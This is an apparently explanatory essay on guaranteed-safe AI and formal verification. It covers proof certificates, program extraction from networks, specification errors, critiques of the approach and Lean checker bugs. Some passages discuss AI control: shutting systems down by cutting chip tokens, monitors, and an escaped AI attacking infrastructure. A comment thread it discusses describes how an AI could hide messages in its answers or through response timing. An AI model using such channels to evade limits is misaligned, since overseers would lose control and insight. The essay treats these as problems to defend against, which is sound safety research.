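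Here the trained network is itself the certificate, but it is outside the trusted base because the solver has checked it over the whole region. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one such verifier, accepts a candidate found "through learning or other means". *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that the unlikely pairing of an imprecise learner with a formal verifier works on a surprising variety of problems.

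The solver and $f$ remain in the trusted base. If the tyres lose grip far from the centre and the true rate is $-x + 0.3x^3$, a car at 1.9 metres moves outwards, even though the certificate covers that position. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), most methods for learning barrier functions together with controllers assume full knowledge of the system and rely on solvers whose running time grows exponentially, so the methods scale poorly to deep networks.

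*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that the system is fully known by first training a network to learn its behaviour. A second network then supplies the controller and $V$, and a solver checks the conditions. But a proof about the learned model carries over to the real system only if the two are close enough. Under the strict view, the limit on their difference also needs justifying, and for an unknown system that justification must involve data.

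### Turning a network into code

Tegmark and Omohundro go further than checking a network's output. They expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks. People would use networks to learn, then extract what the networks have learned as ordinary software and verify that software.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tested the extraction step on recurrent networks, which process a list one item at a time and keep a hidden state between items. Their program, MIPS, works as follows:

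1. It searches for the smallest network that performs a task with perfect accuracy on test data.
2. It rewrites the network's parameters in a simpler form that leaves the behaviour unchanged.
3. It looks for clusters in the hidden states and tries to match each cluster to a set of bits or whole numbers.
4. It searches for short formulas that describe how these bits or numbers change, and writes them out as a Python program.

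In the network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the answer's current digit and the carry bit. The resulting program is the method children learn at school. To add 011 and 001, it starts from the right, adds 1 and 1, writes 0 and carries 1. The next column gives 0 with another carry, and the last gives 1, so the answer is 100.

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, excluding any that their networks could not learn perfectly. MIPS solved 32, including three of four simple physics problems. GPT-4 Turbo, writing code from examples of the same tasks, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. MIPS added binary numbers correctly but failed in bases 3 to 7. It typically failed when noise blurred the clusters or when the network stored information as continuous quantities instead of whole numbers.

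Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved when the program was 100 per cent accurate on test data. They proved only the binary adder correct for all inputs, by hand in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Extracted programs can also be hard to read. Without the simplification in step 2, the program that adds up the last five numbers contained constants such as 198 and 483, which made it hard to see what it computed. The simplified version stores five numbers and adds them.

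For the adder, though, anyone can state what a correct answer is. Extracting a program from the stop-sign detector would remove the network from the system, but it would still be unclear what to prove about the program, because there is no formal statement of when a stop sign is visible. If the program were short, a person might at least be able to read its rules and object to them, but nobody knows whether a good stop-sign detector has a short equivalent.

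Tegmark's later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, relies on newer results in which language models write verified code directly. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked ready-made language models to write programs that meet them, with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the problems in Dafny, 44 per cent in a verified form of Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. On the easier task of proving given Dafny code correct, the success rate rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. Adding a description in ordinary language made no significant difference.

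These results are strong evidence that finding proofs about software is becoming easier, and later models probably do better. They are not evidence that knowledge can be extracted from a network, because the models started from a specification that somebody had already written. Tegmark conjectures that extraction gets easier with intelligence. Cats can't write down any of what they know, people can turn a modest fraction of their knowledge into code, and he expects the fraction to keep growing. If he is right, the most capable networks will be the easiest to replace with code. But networks that can explain more may also know far more that is hard to explain, and no experiment supports the conjecture yet.

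### Specifying the whole car

Many specifications don't need to define the difficult concept. *CAMUS* (2019), a framework for building formal specifications of perception systems using simulators, points out that nobody has an exact characterisation of what a pedestrian is or looks like. Seshia and colleagues propose a rule for the whole car that doesn't need one. The car must keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving, whether the object is a pedestrian, a dog or a fallen branch.

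Such a rule gets its strength from assumptions about the rest of the system. Suppose the car drives at 15 metres per second, reacts within half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It stops after 30 metres and 3.5 seconds. Someone walking towards it at 2 metres per second covers 7 metres in that time. To stay at least 1 metre away, the car therefore has to start braking when an object ahead is 38 metres away. An engineer can prove this, provided that:

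- the sensors report every object within 38 metres;
- the brakes and the road surface allow that deceleration (at 1 metre per second squared, as on ice, stopping alone takes 120 metres);
- nothing approaches faster than 2 metres per second;
- nobody steps out from behind a parked van closer than 38 metres away.

Seshia and colleagues want the car to monitor its assumptions while it drives. Ideally, the engineers would find the weakest assumptions that guarantee the rule, in a form the car can check efficiently and explain to a human operator. A car can measure its own braking and the speed of an approaching cyclist, but it is much harder for it to check that its sensors have missed nothing, since it has no record of missed objects. Adding a second kind of sensor helps. If each of two sensors misses one object in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both miss the same object once in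 a million. But fog affects both cameras and laser scanners, so their failures are not fully independent.

The specification therefore no longer has to define a pedestrian, but it now assumes that the sensors can tell when something is there. This is progress, because radar can detect an obstacle without a trained network, and engineers can test it with a dummy on a track. The approach works less well when the car also has to ignore harmless objects. A car that brakes for every plastic bag and cloud of steam would be safe by this rule but not much use, and a network that filters them out would be back inside the trusted base. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for this kind of analysis, keeps the network and searches in simulation for situations where the network's mistakes make the whole car break the rule. This finds faults, but the results depend on how well the simulation matches the real world.

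### What physics leaves open

If every module has a proof from physical laws, the chain of trust seems to end at physics. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thinks that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues have a good answer. Current theories are extremely accurate in the conditions where machines operate, so engineers did not have to recalculate their bridges when Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity. A specification can also require the system to stay within those conditions.

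Physical laws describe how a state develops, but not which state the world is in. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on what human cells contain, which nobody can deduce from the laws. They say that people must infer such facts from observations and allow for the uncertainty. Anyone who vouches for a drug's safety therefore relies on samples of cells and on a judgement that they resemble the patients' cells.

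The same is true of a module made by engineers. A proof about a chip starts from its layout, so somebody has to establish that the factory produced that layout. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which a hidden capacitor, charged by a rare instruction, opens a way into the chip. They propose verified manufacturing, tamper sensors that erase secret keys, and designs that allow inspection, but they list provably valid sensors and a formal theory of tamper detection among the unsolved problems. The hierarchy can therefore reduce the number of physical parts that people must vouch for, perhaps to a few well-guarded ones, but people still have to establish by observation that those parts exist as described.

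### Whether explicit software can compete

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of the programme, argues that explicit software will perform worse than learned systems on the tasks that suit learning best. If he is right, a company that replaces its networks with verified code will have a worse product than its rivals, and few companies will do it.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance from moving a good algorithm out of the network that found it and into ordinary software, which they think can run it just as fast. In their view, networks are powerful because training can improve them in many small steps, not because people can't read them.

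A network can trivially be rewritten as code, because it is already a long series of multiplications and additions. Anyone can write those out in Python and get the same performance, but the result is as hard to verify as the network. Tegmark and Omohundro need the stronger claim that an equivalent program exists which people or provers can verify. MIPS found such programs for addition and running totals, where the best algorithm is short. Recognising faces or translating novels may depend on millions of small regularities that no short program captures. Programmers tried for decades to write explicit software for such tasks, and learned systems overtook them, so the burden is on Tegmark and Omohundro to show that verifiable programs exist for them.

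The objection applies less to the gatekeeper. Omohundro has answered critics by stressing that there is no need to eliminate machine learning, because a network can compute in any way as long as it supplies a proof with each solution. Dalrymple and colleagues give a related reason for checking an AI system's behaviour against a model instead of making the system itself readable. The rules of chess are simpler than a policy that plays chess well, so a short program with no skill at chess can confirm that an opaque player makes only legal moves.

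The operating system can check a program once and reuse the result each time it runs, but an AI system that acts in new situations needs a new proof for each one, and finding it takes time. Much of what people want from AI systems, such as a tactful letter or a plausible diagnosis, also has no formal specification. A gatekeeper can prevent the letter-writing system from opening network connections, but it can't check whether the letter is tactful. Tegmark and Omohundro would address competition with a global legal standard requiring powerful hardware to refuse any code without a proof of compliance, so that nobody could gain an advantage by skipping the proof. This depends on worldwide agreement and on secure hardware that doesn't yet exist.

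### Properties within reach

This approach already works where engineers define all the terms in the specification. People built the operating-system kernel seL4 with formal proofs of its properties, an effort Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan". Tegmark said in his talk that his group and a partner foundation were verifying the messaging app Signal, which would be the first verified app of its kind. The Lean proofs of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes results are more mathematically ambitious, and mathematics has exact definitions throughout. Learned certificates have extended the approach to controlling physical systems whose equations engineers know.

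Dalrymple and colleagues list further targets that need no complicated specification. They include computers that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place, stop after a set date or need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep running. The list also includes DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens, though critics dispute how much a proof could establish about them. These properties would be valuable even if nobody ever formalised harm. For example, a regulator could shut down a dangerous AI system by cutting off its chips' tokens, without understanding anything about its network.

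Even these specifications depend on assumptions that the people writing them must get right. A chip that works only in one country relies on a location signal. A login system proven correct still admits a thief with a stolen password. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof that the lock opened only for the correct code would have been valid that whole time.

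## The objection that the problem has only been moved

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI regard the launch code of eight zeros as the normal case, in that the proof is valid but the danger lies in something nobody proved. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds imagines developers offering him a world model, a specification and a proof that the AI system is safe relative to both. His answer is that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to convince him that the model is accurate enough. He would rather that person spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen.

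Hatfield-Dodds likes formal methods. He has maintained Hypothesis, a Python testing library that can also verify programs with a solver, and he estimates that about a million developers use it. He distinguishes four levels: the properties people want, the specification, the code that implements it, and reality. A proof can connect the first three levels but can't connect the code to reality.

Another of his arguments is that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. Nora Ammann largely accepts this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, her reply to him and other critics. She answers that the guarantees concern a formal world model, which might contain small networks but nothing of that size. He also doubts that people could stay safe by building only tools that answer questions, because anyone can ask a tool for the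 best next action, carry it out and ask again in a loop. This is a good argument against relying on tools that answer in ordinary language, but not against a gatekeeper, which would still require a proof for each action in the loop.

Andrew Dickson, the critic Ammann quotes most, uses the Perseverance rover's Mars landing as his example. Engineers had verified that the onboard software would not fail because of bugs in its own code. They had no proof that the rover would land, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson expects guarantees about AI systems to be similarly limited, covering simplified models over short periods. He also thinks that AI helps most with proving, but that the hardest work is modelling and specification. If that work has to wait for superhuman AI, the help will come too late.

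The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich goes further in a comment that Ammann quotes. "Safety in an open world cannot be proved", he writes, because a proof would need a perfect measure of what its makers don't know. If a verifier bounds the risk inside a model at 0.01 per cent, and there is a 1 per cent chance that something outside the model happens, the total risk could be as high as 1.01 per cent. Dietterich is right that nobody can calculate the 1 per cent from within the model, but a useful guarantee needs only an upper limit on it. Engineers can sometimes defend a limit, for instance for a lift that has run for decades in the same building, though in a new situation any limit is a judgement.

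### The same argument about ordinary programs

Computer scientists had this dispute about ordinary software decades before anyone proposed to verify an AI system. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians don't believe a theorem merely because a proof exists. They explain the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other people simplify it, generalise it and use it. This process exposes errors, though sometimes slowly. A published proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before someone found the flaw. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis imagined a verifier that produces 20,000 lines of proof for a 300-line program, and concluded that program verification was "bound to fail" because nobody would read those lines.

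That conclusion has not held up well. The paper treated fully automatic verifiers as out of the question and assumed that people would have to read the proofs. Today a kernel can check a proof that no person has read, and people can apply the social process the paper described to the kernel, which is short enough to read.

Another of their objections has held up much better. The requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other can't itself be formal. They added that a proof that a program agrees with its specification is valuable only if people developed the two independently. In practice, programmers adjust each to fit the other until they match. A similar problem arises when a stop-sign detector and a driving network learn from the same photographs, and it would also arise if one language model drafted the world model, the specification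 and the controller.

Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argued from a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Officers doubted the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York. The radar had detected the rising moon. Smith pointed out that proving the program correct would not have helped. The designers' model of the sky did not account for the moon reflecting radar, so a specification based on that model would have omitted it too.

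Smith distinguished the relationship between a program and a model from the relationship between the model and the world. Logicians have a precise theory of the first and, according to him, no theory of the second. A so-called proof of correctness therefore shows only that two formal descriptions agree, which he called relative consistency. In his example, a program must split a number $C$ into $A$ and $B$ with $A \times B = C$. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. If the programmer forbids the number 1, it may return −1 and −14. In each case the program satisfies a specification that fails to express what the programmer wanted. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, has more recently made the same point about consistency, and she traces nearly all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements.

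The philosopher James Fetzer drew the most radical conclusion in *Program verification* (1988): verification could not, even in theory, completely guarantee how programs perform. He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that a program running on a machine causes physical events, and nobody can establish by deduction alone what a physical thing will do.

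Fetzer's article provoked many angry letters. In 1989, Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* treated the dispute as a case of the old puzzle of how mathematics can apply to the physical world at all. A theorem about a model tells people something about the world if the model fits, and usually nobody can prove that it does. The same is true of every engineering calculation, so unless there is something special about computers, Fetzer's argument gives no more reason to reject verified programs than to reject the equations used to design a bridge. Barwise thought models of computers are, if anything, better than most, because people built the machines and know how they work.

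But Barwise's defence works only for models as good as those engineers have of bridges and computers. Nobody has a comparable model of rush-hour traffic or of what people do with a chatbot's advice.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport answered the 1979 paper at once, in a *Letter to the Editor* of the same journal. He praised its observations but rejected its conclusions, because the paper offered readers a choice between engineers who ignore verification and naive enthusiasts who expect everything from it. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, takes a similar middle position. Programmers assume that the hardware, the operating system and the compiler work, and people verifying a security system usually assume that nobody can break the encryption. He thinks people have to address every such assumption somehow, but not necessarily with a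 proof.

### Which step the earlier views deny

The objection needs more than the observation that proofs are about models. Set out in full, it runs:

1. A proof that an AI system is safe holds only relative to a specification and a world model.
2. Anyone who relies on the proof therefore needs grounds for believing that both fit the world.
3. Another proof can't supply those grounds, because it would again be about a formal description.
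4. For the dangers that matter most, finding those grounds is about as hard as showing directly that the AI system is safe.
5. So the proof saves little, and people should study the dangers themselves.

The debate of the 1970s and 1980s was mostly about the first three steps, which are hard to dispute. Hatfield-Dodds's argument also needs the fourth. Moving a problem is progress if it becomes easier to solve. For example, a gatekeeper can make an AI system find a proof and then only has to check it.

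Xie and colleagues can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth, since engineers can test a detector once and reuse it. Dalrymple and colleagues also reject the fourth step when they ask for readable world models. Whether either answer works depends on the case. A stop-sign detector is easier to test than a whole driving network, but a network that detects distress may be no easier to test than the car's behaviour towards distressed people.

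Bengio and his collaborators dispute the second step because nobody has to vouch for any single theory in a posterior. Someone still needs grounds for trusting the prior and the network's training. A regulator also removes the need for grounds by declaring a detector official, but only when the question is whether a car complies.

Tegmark and Omohundro come closest to denying the third step, because they propose a chain of proofs down to the laws of physics, but people still have to establish by observation what a factory built. Their stronger answer is to choose properties for which the fourth step is false. For example, it is much easier to establish that a chip checks passwords as described than that an AI system will never do harm.

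### Can a DNA synthesiser prove its products harmless?

DNA synthesisers build DNA to order, so a malicious customer could use one to make a virus. Tegmark and Omohundro want these machines to refuse any order that doesn't come with a proof of compliance. Hatfield-Dodds takes them to mean a proof that the DNA is safe for humans, which he says would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and he gives the example of recently discovered RNA in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles. Dickson argues that predicting a new virus's effects would require physically simulating an entire body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in a single simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

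Omohundro has since replied, in a comment below Ammann's post, that he and Tegmark had in mind a machine that provably makes only the sequences on a list drawn up by something like a biosafety board, and that they never proposed an automatic judge of which sequences are safe. Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, which implies a list of forbidden sequences. Ammann proposes a test instead of a list. So the two sides have been arguing about at least four different proofs, each of which leaves people with something different to establish.

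| What the machine would prove | What people would still have to establish |
|---|---|
| Every product is harmless to humans | how any possible sequence affects a human body |
| It never makes a forbidden sequence | that the list of forbidden sequences has no dangerous gaps |
| It makes only permitted sequences | that each permitted sequence is safe, including in combination with others |
| It makes no virus that can enter human cells | that the model of cell entry misses no route |

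The critics' arguments are decisive against the first row but much weaker against a list of permitted sequences, which the machine can check without any knowledge of biology. A board can take months over each entry, and nothing an AI system tells the machine can get a forbidden sequence past the list. But researchers constantly need sequences that nobody has made before, and each would have to wait for the board.

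Ammann's test replaces an infeasible modelling task with a smaller one. She agrees that predicting how often an infected person will cough would require simulating far too much. But to guarantee that a virus can't infect anyone, it should be enough to show that it can't get into a human cell. She suggests modelling how each protein encoded by the virus's genes interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, in a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. The virus passes if no pair lets it in. The test is deliberately conservative and would also reject some useful gene therapies.

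This answers the claim that only a simulation of the whole body would do. The guarantee still depends on several biological claims, however:

- The model must include everything a virus can attach to. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a list of proteins alone is not enough.
- Checking one pair at a time must be enough. HIV normally uses two different surface proteins in turn, and a test that looks for a single pair sufficient for entry could clear it.
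- The harm must require entry into human cells by the virus's own means. A virus that destroys wheat could cause a famine without infecting anybody, and a person could insert dangerous DNA into cells with laboratory tools.
- The model must predict correctly whether two proteins interact. The leading tools for predicting how proteins fold and bind, such as AlphaFold, are trained networks, so a learned component would probably return to the trusted base.

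Biologists can study each of these claims in a laboratory, unlike the claim that a sequence is harmless. But the test would be hard to make both safe and useful. Checking a virus with 10 proteins against a list of 3,000 human surface proteins involves 30,000 pairs. If the model raises a false alarm on one harmless pair in 10,000, a harmless virus causes three false alarms on average. Only about 5 per cent of harmless viruses would then pass, assuming the false alarms are independent. For 90 per cent to pass, the model could raise no more than about four false alarms per million pairs. The easiest way to achieve that is to make the model less sensitive, but it may then miss a real route into the cell.

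Ammann expects this problem, since many drugs also bind to human proteins. She would add a second stage, in which researchers look for an antibody against each suspicious protein and machines are blocked from making any sequence that lacks one. The safety of the remaining sequences then depends on doctors having the antibodies in time. She says the whole scheme is too hard for current capabilities.

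Dickson raises one more difficulty, which applies to all four rows of the table. The owner of a synthesiser has a proof about a machine, but she also needs to know that it is about the machine on her bench. Ammann would attach the proof to the machine with cryptographic authentication, but acknowledges that this helps only if people can also trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

### Stated assumptions and checkable ones

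Ammann's more general reply is that every strategy for making AI systems safe relies on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong. She doubts that guaranteed-safe AI needs more of them, or more contentious ones, than other approaches do. Its advantage is that it makes them explicit, so different people can audit them. By contrast, when a developer trains a chatbot on a written list of principles, readers can see the principles but not how they affect the chatbot's behaviour.

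The Thule false alarm partly supports her. If the designers had written "nothing above the horizon reflects radar except aircraft and missiles", an astronomer could have objected at once. Critics can challenge a written list of assumptions much more easily than an opaque network.

However, nobody can write down every assumption. Smith illustrates this with a contract for a refrigerator that specifies the temperature, power consumption, price and volume. A supplier could meet all of these terms and still deliver one that weighs more than a ton or throws things across the kitchen when someone opens the door. Buyers rely on common sense to cover such cases, which a verifier lacks. Probably no designer had ever thought of the assumption that caused the alarm at Thule, so asking the designers to list their assumptions might not have revealed it.

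Even a clearly stated assumption may be impossible to check, and the discussion below Ammann's post contains an example. She suggested preventing an AI system from smuggling hidden messages into its answers by asking only questions that have a provably unique correct answer. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which limits its influence to one bit per question. Another commenter asked how anyone could find a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A third derived one from Ammann's idea by assuming that people are safe from any manipulation that uses fewer than $N$ bits and letting them consult the system at most $N$ times.

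This assumption is explicit, but nobody knows a good value for $N$. Twenty questions allow $2^{20}$ patterns of answers and refusals, or about a million. That is far fewer than the number of possible conversations, but testing whether any pattern is harmful would mean exposing people to possible harm. The commenter also pointed out that the system could send information through its timing. If observers can distinguish 1,000 delays, each answer can carry about ten extra bits.

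Explicit assumptions are better, but only to a limited extent. An explicit assumption about a drone's braking distance is valuable because engineers can measure that distance outdoors. Stating an assumption about human psychology shows people where the guarantee is weakest, but it doesn't give them a way to strengthen it.

### Threat models and safety cases

The same question applies to the critics' own methods. A threat model is a model in Smith's sense, because it includes some dangers and leaves out others. A team listing the threats to the station at Thule could have overlooked the moon just as easily as a team writing a specification. Smith argues that all reasoning relies on partial models, including that of an officer with a few seconds to decide, and he suggests negotiating treaties to slow weapons systems down.

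Threat modelling is useful because it starts from the world instead of from what a formal language can express, takes little effort, and can include dangers such as a bribed guard. But it doesn't establish that a particular defence works. For the drone that must not cross a boundary, a good threat modeller would ask about a strong tailwind, but the engineers would still have to recalculate the stopping distance. A proof can then cover every approach to the boundary, while the threat model only identifies wind as a danger.

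The two methods are therefore less opposed than Hatfield-Dodds suggests, because threat modelling is also how people find out what to put into a specification. His complaint about wasted effort depends on how much work the proof takes. The vericoding results suggest that proofs are becoming easier to produce, which supports Dickson's view that AI helps most with proving. They also weaken the complaint, because people would spend most of their time on modelling, much of which they would need for a threat model anyway.

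A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The evidence can be a proof for one step and test results for another. A safety case has an advantage over a bare proof because it can include "the world model fits the real road" as a claim that needs its own evidence. But no kernel can check a safety case. Readers have to notice weak steps themselves, and the company that wrote the argument usually wants them to accept it.

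The remaining alternative is to rely on experience. Smith notes that people accept most programs because they have worked for a while in their intended setting, with room for failures along the way. This is the only method that tests the relationship between the model and the world, and it is why people trust bridges. It doesn't work when the first failure is a catastrophe. Smith's example was the proposed American missile defence system, which nobody could ever test in the war it was for. Simulation doesn't solve this problem, since programmers build simulations from the same kind of model.

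### One imperfect layer among several

Some people who work on formal methods for AI safety have given up on a complete guarantee. They compare safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, and regard verified software as one slice. A proof can remove mistakes made in turning a specification into code, but not mistakes in the specification itself or side channels, which are physical leaks such as timing or power consumption that the specification doesn't mention. They see little hope in proving things about large neural networks or in specifying human values. They would rather verify software that an escaped AI system might attack, such as remote login programs or power grid controls.

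The value of such a layer depends on whether it protects against accidents or attacks. If a fifth of a machine's accidental failures come from software bugs, a perfect proof of the software prevents that fifth. But an attacker who finds no bugs in the software will try the specification, the hardware or the staff instead, so the proof helps only to the extent that those are harder to exploit than the bugs would have been.

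Layers also address a concern that De Millo and colleagues raised in 1979. They described a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe a system can't fail leave out the safeguards that would have limited the damage. They quoted the designers of a programming language who had made no special provision for handling errors, because they expected every program in it to be verified.

Ammann wants to keep such safeguards, including a monitor that watches for departures from the world model. One reply to her post, evidently from Hatfield-Dodds, calls monitoring an excellent idea that would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. But a person can consistently want both, because a relative guarantee covers what happens as long as the model is right, and a monitor looks for signs that it is wrong. The criticism is fair when someone uses "guarantee" without saying what it is relative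 to. One commenter who works on guaranteed-safe AI and favours the layered view thinks the name is a misnomer for that reason.

The same reply makes a stronger criticism, that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but switch to the dangers of advanced AI in general when explaining why it matters. This only partly applies to Ammann's post, because she acknowledges that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for electricity grids, supply chains and the management of research, and argues that securing many such domains would leave a dangerous AI system with fewer ways to cause havoc. Her argument is coherent, but it is mostly about protecting the world against AI systems, and it promises much less about the systems themselves.

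Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds both favour a portfolio of methods, but they disagree about how much of it this one deserves. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone will verify an interesting safety property with a model that is both sound and precise enough to be useful. He calls the programme vaporware, a product that exists only in announcements, and says he would love to see a demonstration project and perhaps lose his bet. Another commenter thought this unfair in early 2025, when the framework was less than a year old and ARIA and others were already funding projects that could test it.

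## Can people check the specifications where the chain ends?

Most defenders of guaranteed-safe AI would end the chain of trust at something a person reads, such as a braking model written as a short program, a rule about minimum distances or a list of permitted DNA sequences. They expect a competent reader to notice any errors. Engineers who verify ordinary software have ended their proofs at specifications people read for decades, so there is evidence on how often readers notice errors.

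### What people missed in verified software

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for mistakes in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which together contain about 108,000 lines of code. Each system keeps data on several servers at once and comes with machine-checked proofs about how the servers behave. The researchers read the code and the specifications, tested the systems under conditions such as repeated network messages and failing disks, and found 16 bugs.

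| System | Bugs in the specification | Bugs in the connecting code | Bugs in the verification tools | Bugs in the proved protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is impressive because a protocol that keeps several servers in agreement is notoriously hard to get right, and Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching specifically for errors in such protocols. All 16 bugs were in the trusted base, mostly in a few hundred lines connecting the verified part to everything else.

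Most bugs in the code connecting the verified part to the network and the disk came from false assumptions about those surroundings, so they resemble errors in a world model. Verdi's developers assumed that a single read from a network connection would return a client's whole request, and the server crashed when only part of it had arrived. Chapar's servers relied on the network never losing or repeating a message, but sent messages by a method that allows both. One of the tool bugs was worse in principle, because IronFleet's build tool reported success if the prover crashed, even for a program that asserted something false.

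The two specification bugs matter most here because they are the kind a reader should catch. IronFleet's specification didn't require a server to carry out each request only once. If the network delivered a payment request twice, a server could take the money twice and still meet the specification. The actual program did remove duplicates, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled this by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew of the gap and that, as they understood it, the correctness condition didn't include this requirement. They added a comment to the code to clarify this. Fonseca and colleagues admit that the omission wasn't obvious to them at first either, though they were experts looking for mistakes.

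The other specification bug was in a test program for Chapar. One client uploads a photo and then a post with the text "Uploaded". Another client reads the post and, if it has that text, reads the photo, which should be there by then. The final check should have been that the photo isn't empty, but it checked the post, which is never empty at that point.

Researchers had found a similar pattern in 2011, when they tested eleven C compilers with randomly generated programs and found bugs in every one. CompCert, the only one with a proof of correctness, had six bugs that made it produce wrong code, all in a part that reads the source program and that the proof didn't cover. Two more bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The next tool in line rejected those instructions, so no faulty program resulted. The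 researchers then spent about six years of processor time testing a newer version of CompCert, and it was the only compiler they tested in which they found no wrong-code bugs.

The developers of the operating-system kernel seL4 go further than most in telling readers what to check. Their list, *What the Proofs Assume*, includes the assumptions that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for one type of processor and about 1,200 lines of startup code are correct, and that the hardware behaves as the model predicts. No device may write to memory without going through the processor unless someone has verified its driver. The proof can't establish that the developers thought of every condition needed for one argument about memory, and on this point they write "you have to trust us". The proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the model includes every channel through which information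 could escape, but the developers state that this is false because the model leaves out timing.

Anyone who wants to trust the seL4 kernel now has a few small pieces to examine instead of many thousands of lines, which is the best argument for ending the chain at a readable text. But seL4 is an unusually favourable case because it is small, experts have studied it for years, and its readers know the subject as well as its authors do.

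### When the proof checker is wrong

Paulson wrote on the mailing list of the proof assistant Isabelle that he had seen many pieces of work spoilt by "unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant ...", but none by a bug in a theorem prover. The seL4 developers agree that a proof's assumptions are much more likely to cause trouble than the prover.

Two bugs reported in Lean in 2026 make proof checkers look less safe, at least against someone trying to deceive them. The first, reported in Lean's release notes on 22 July, let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not affect people who checked suspicious proofs with comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for this. The second bug, reported in the release notes six days later, did affect people who used comparator.

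Ramana Kumar had exposed this second bug with an AI-assisted formal "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The forum user skybrian quotes the developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. For certain definitions, the kernel failed to check one of the arguments. A second checker called nanoda, which a different programmer had written in another language, did check that argument. But the week-old version of nanoda had an unrelated bug, and the bogus proof used both bugs, so both programs accepted it. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because it copied that part of the design.

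The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that followed in September exploited a flaw outside the kernel, in a function that extracts pieces of text. Trail of Bits says that the flaw affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and that it found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method.

These flaws are less worrying than they sound, because a proof of an absurd statement is easy to recognise and makes it clear that the checker has a bug. The developers wrote a fix for the Collatz bug within an hour of the report and released it after a review. Independent checkers also helped, since the deception needed two separate bugs, although AI systems now seem able to find such bugs quickly. An error in a specification is harder to notice, because the proof is valid and the theorem looks sensible.

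### A rule for sorting

A few lines are enough to show how a specification can read correctly and be wrong. Suppose a program must sort a list of numbers, and someone writes:

```
the output has as many items as the input
no item in the output is greater than the item after it
```

Both lines are true of every sorted list, but a program that receives 3, 1, 2 and returns 0, 0, 0 also satisfies them, because neither line connects the output to the input. An engineer who notices this might add that every number in the input must appear in the output, and vice versa. That is still too weak, because for the input 1, 1, 2 the program may return 1, 2, 2. If these are payments, the total has changed from 4 to 5. The specification has to require that each number occurs exactly as often in the output as in the input.

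A program that sorts correctly satisfies all three versions, so the proof succeeds each time and the engineers have no reason to recheck the specification. A specification that demands too little is easier to prove than the right one. If a specification demands too much, the proof fails, and someone will usually investigate.

AI systems are already useful for finding specifications that are impossible to meet. *Vero* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents must build verified software and can object to a specification by proving that it can't be met. Several of their objections were justified. Two rules for decoding text contradicted each other about the equals sign. Seven rules about sequences of bits lacked a necessary condition. Three of these required that combining two sequences preserve the length of the first, but omitted the condition that the two have equal lengths. For the other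 four, a second auditor rejected the first attempt at a repair, so the repairs needed checking too.

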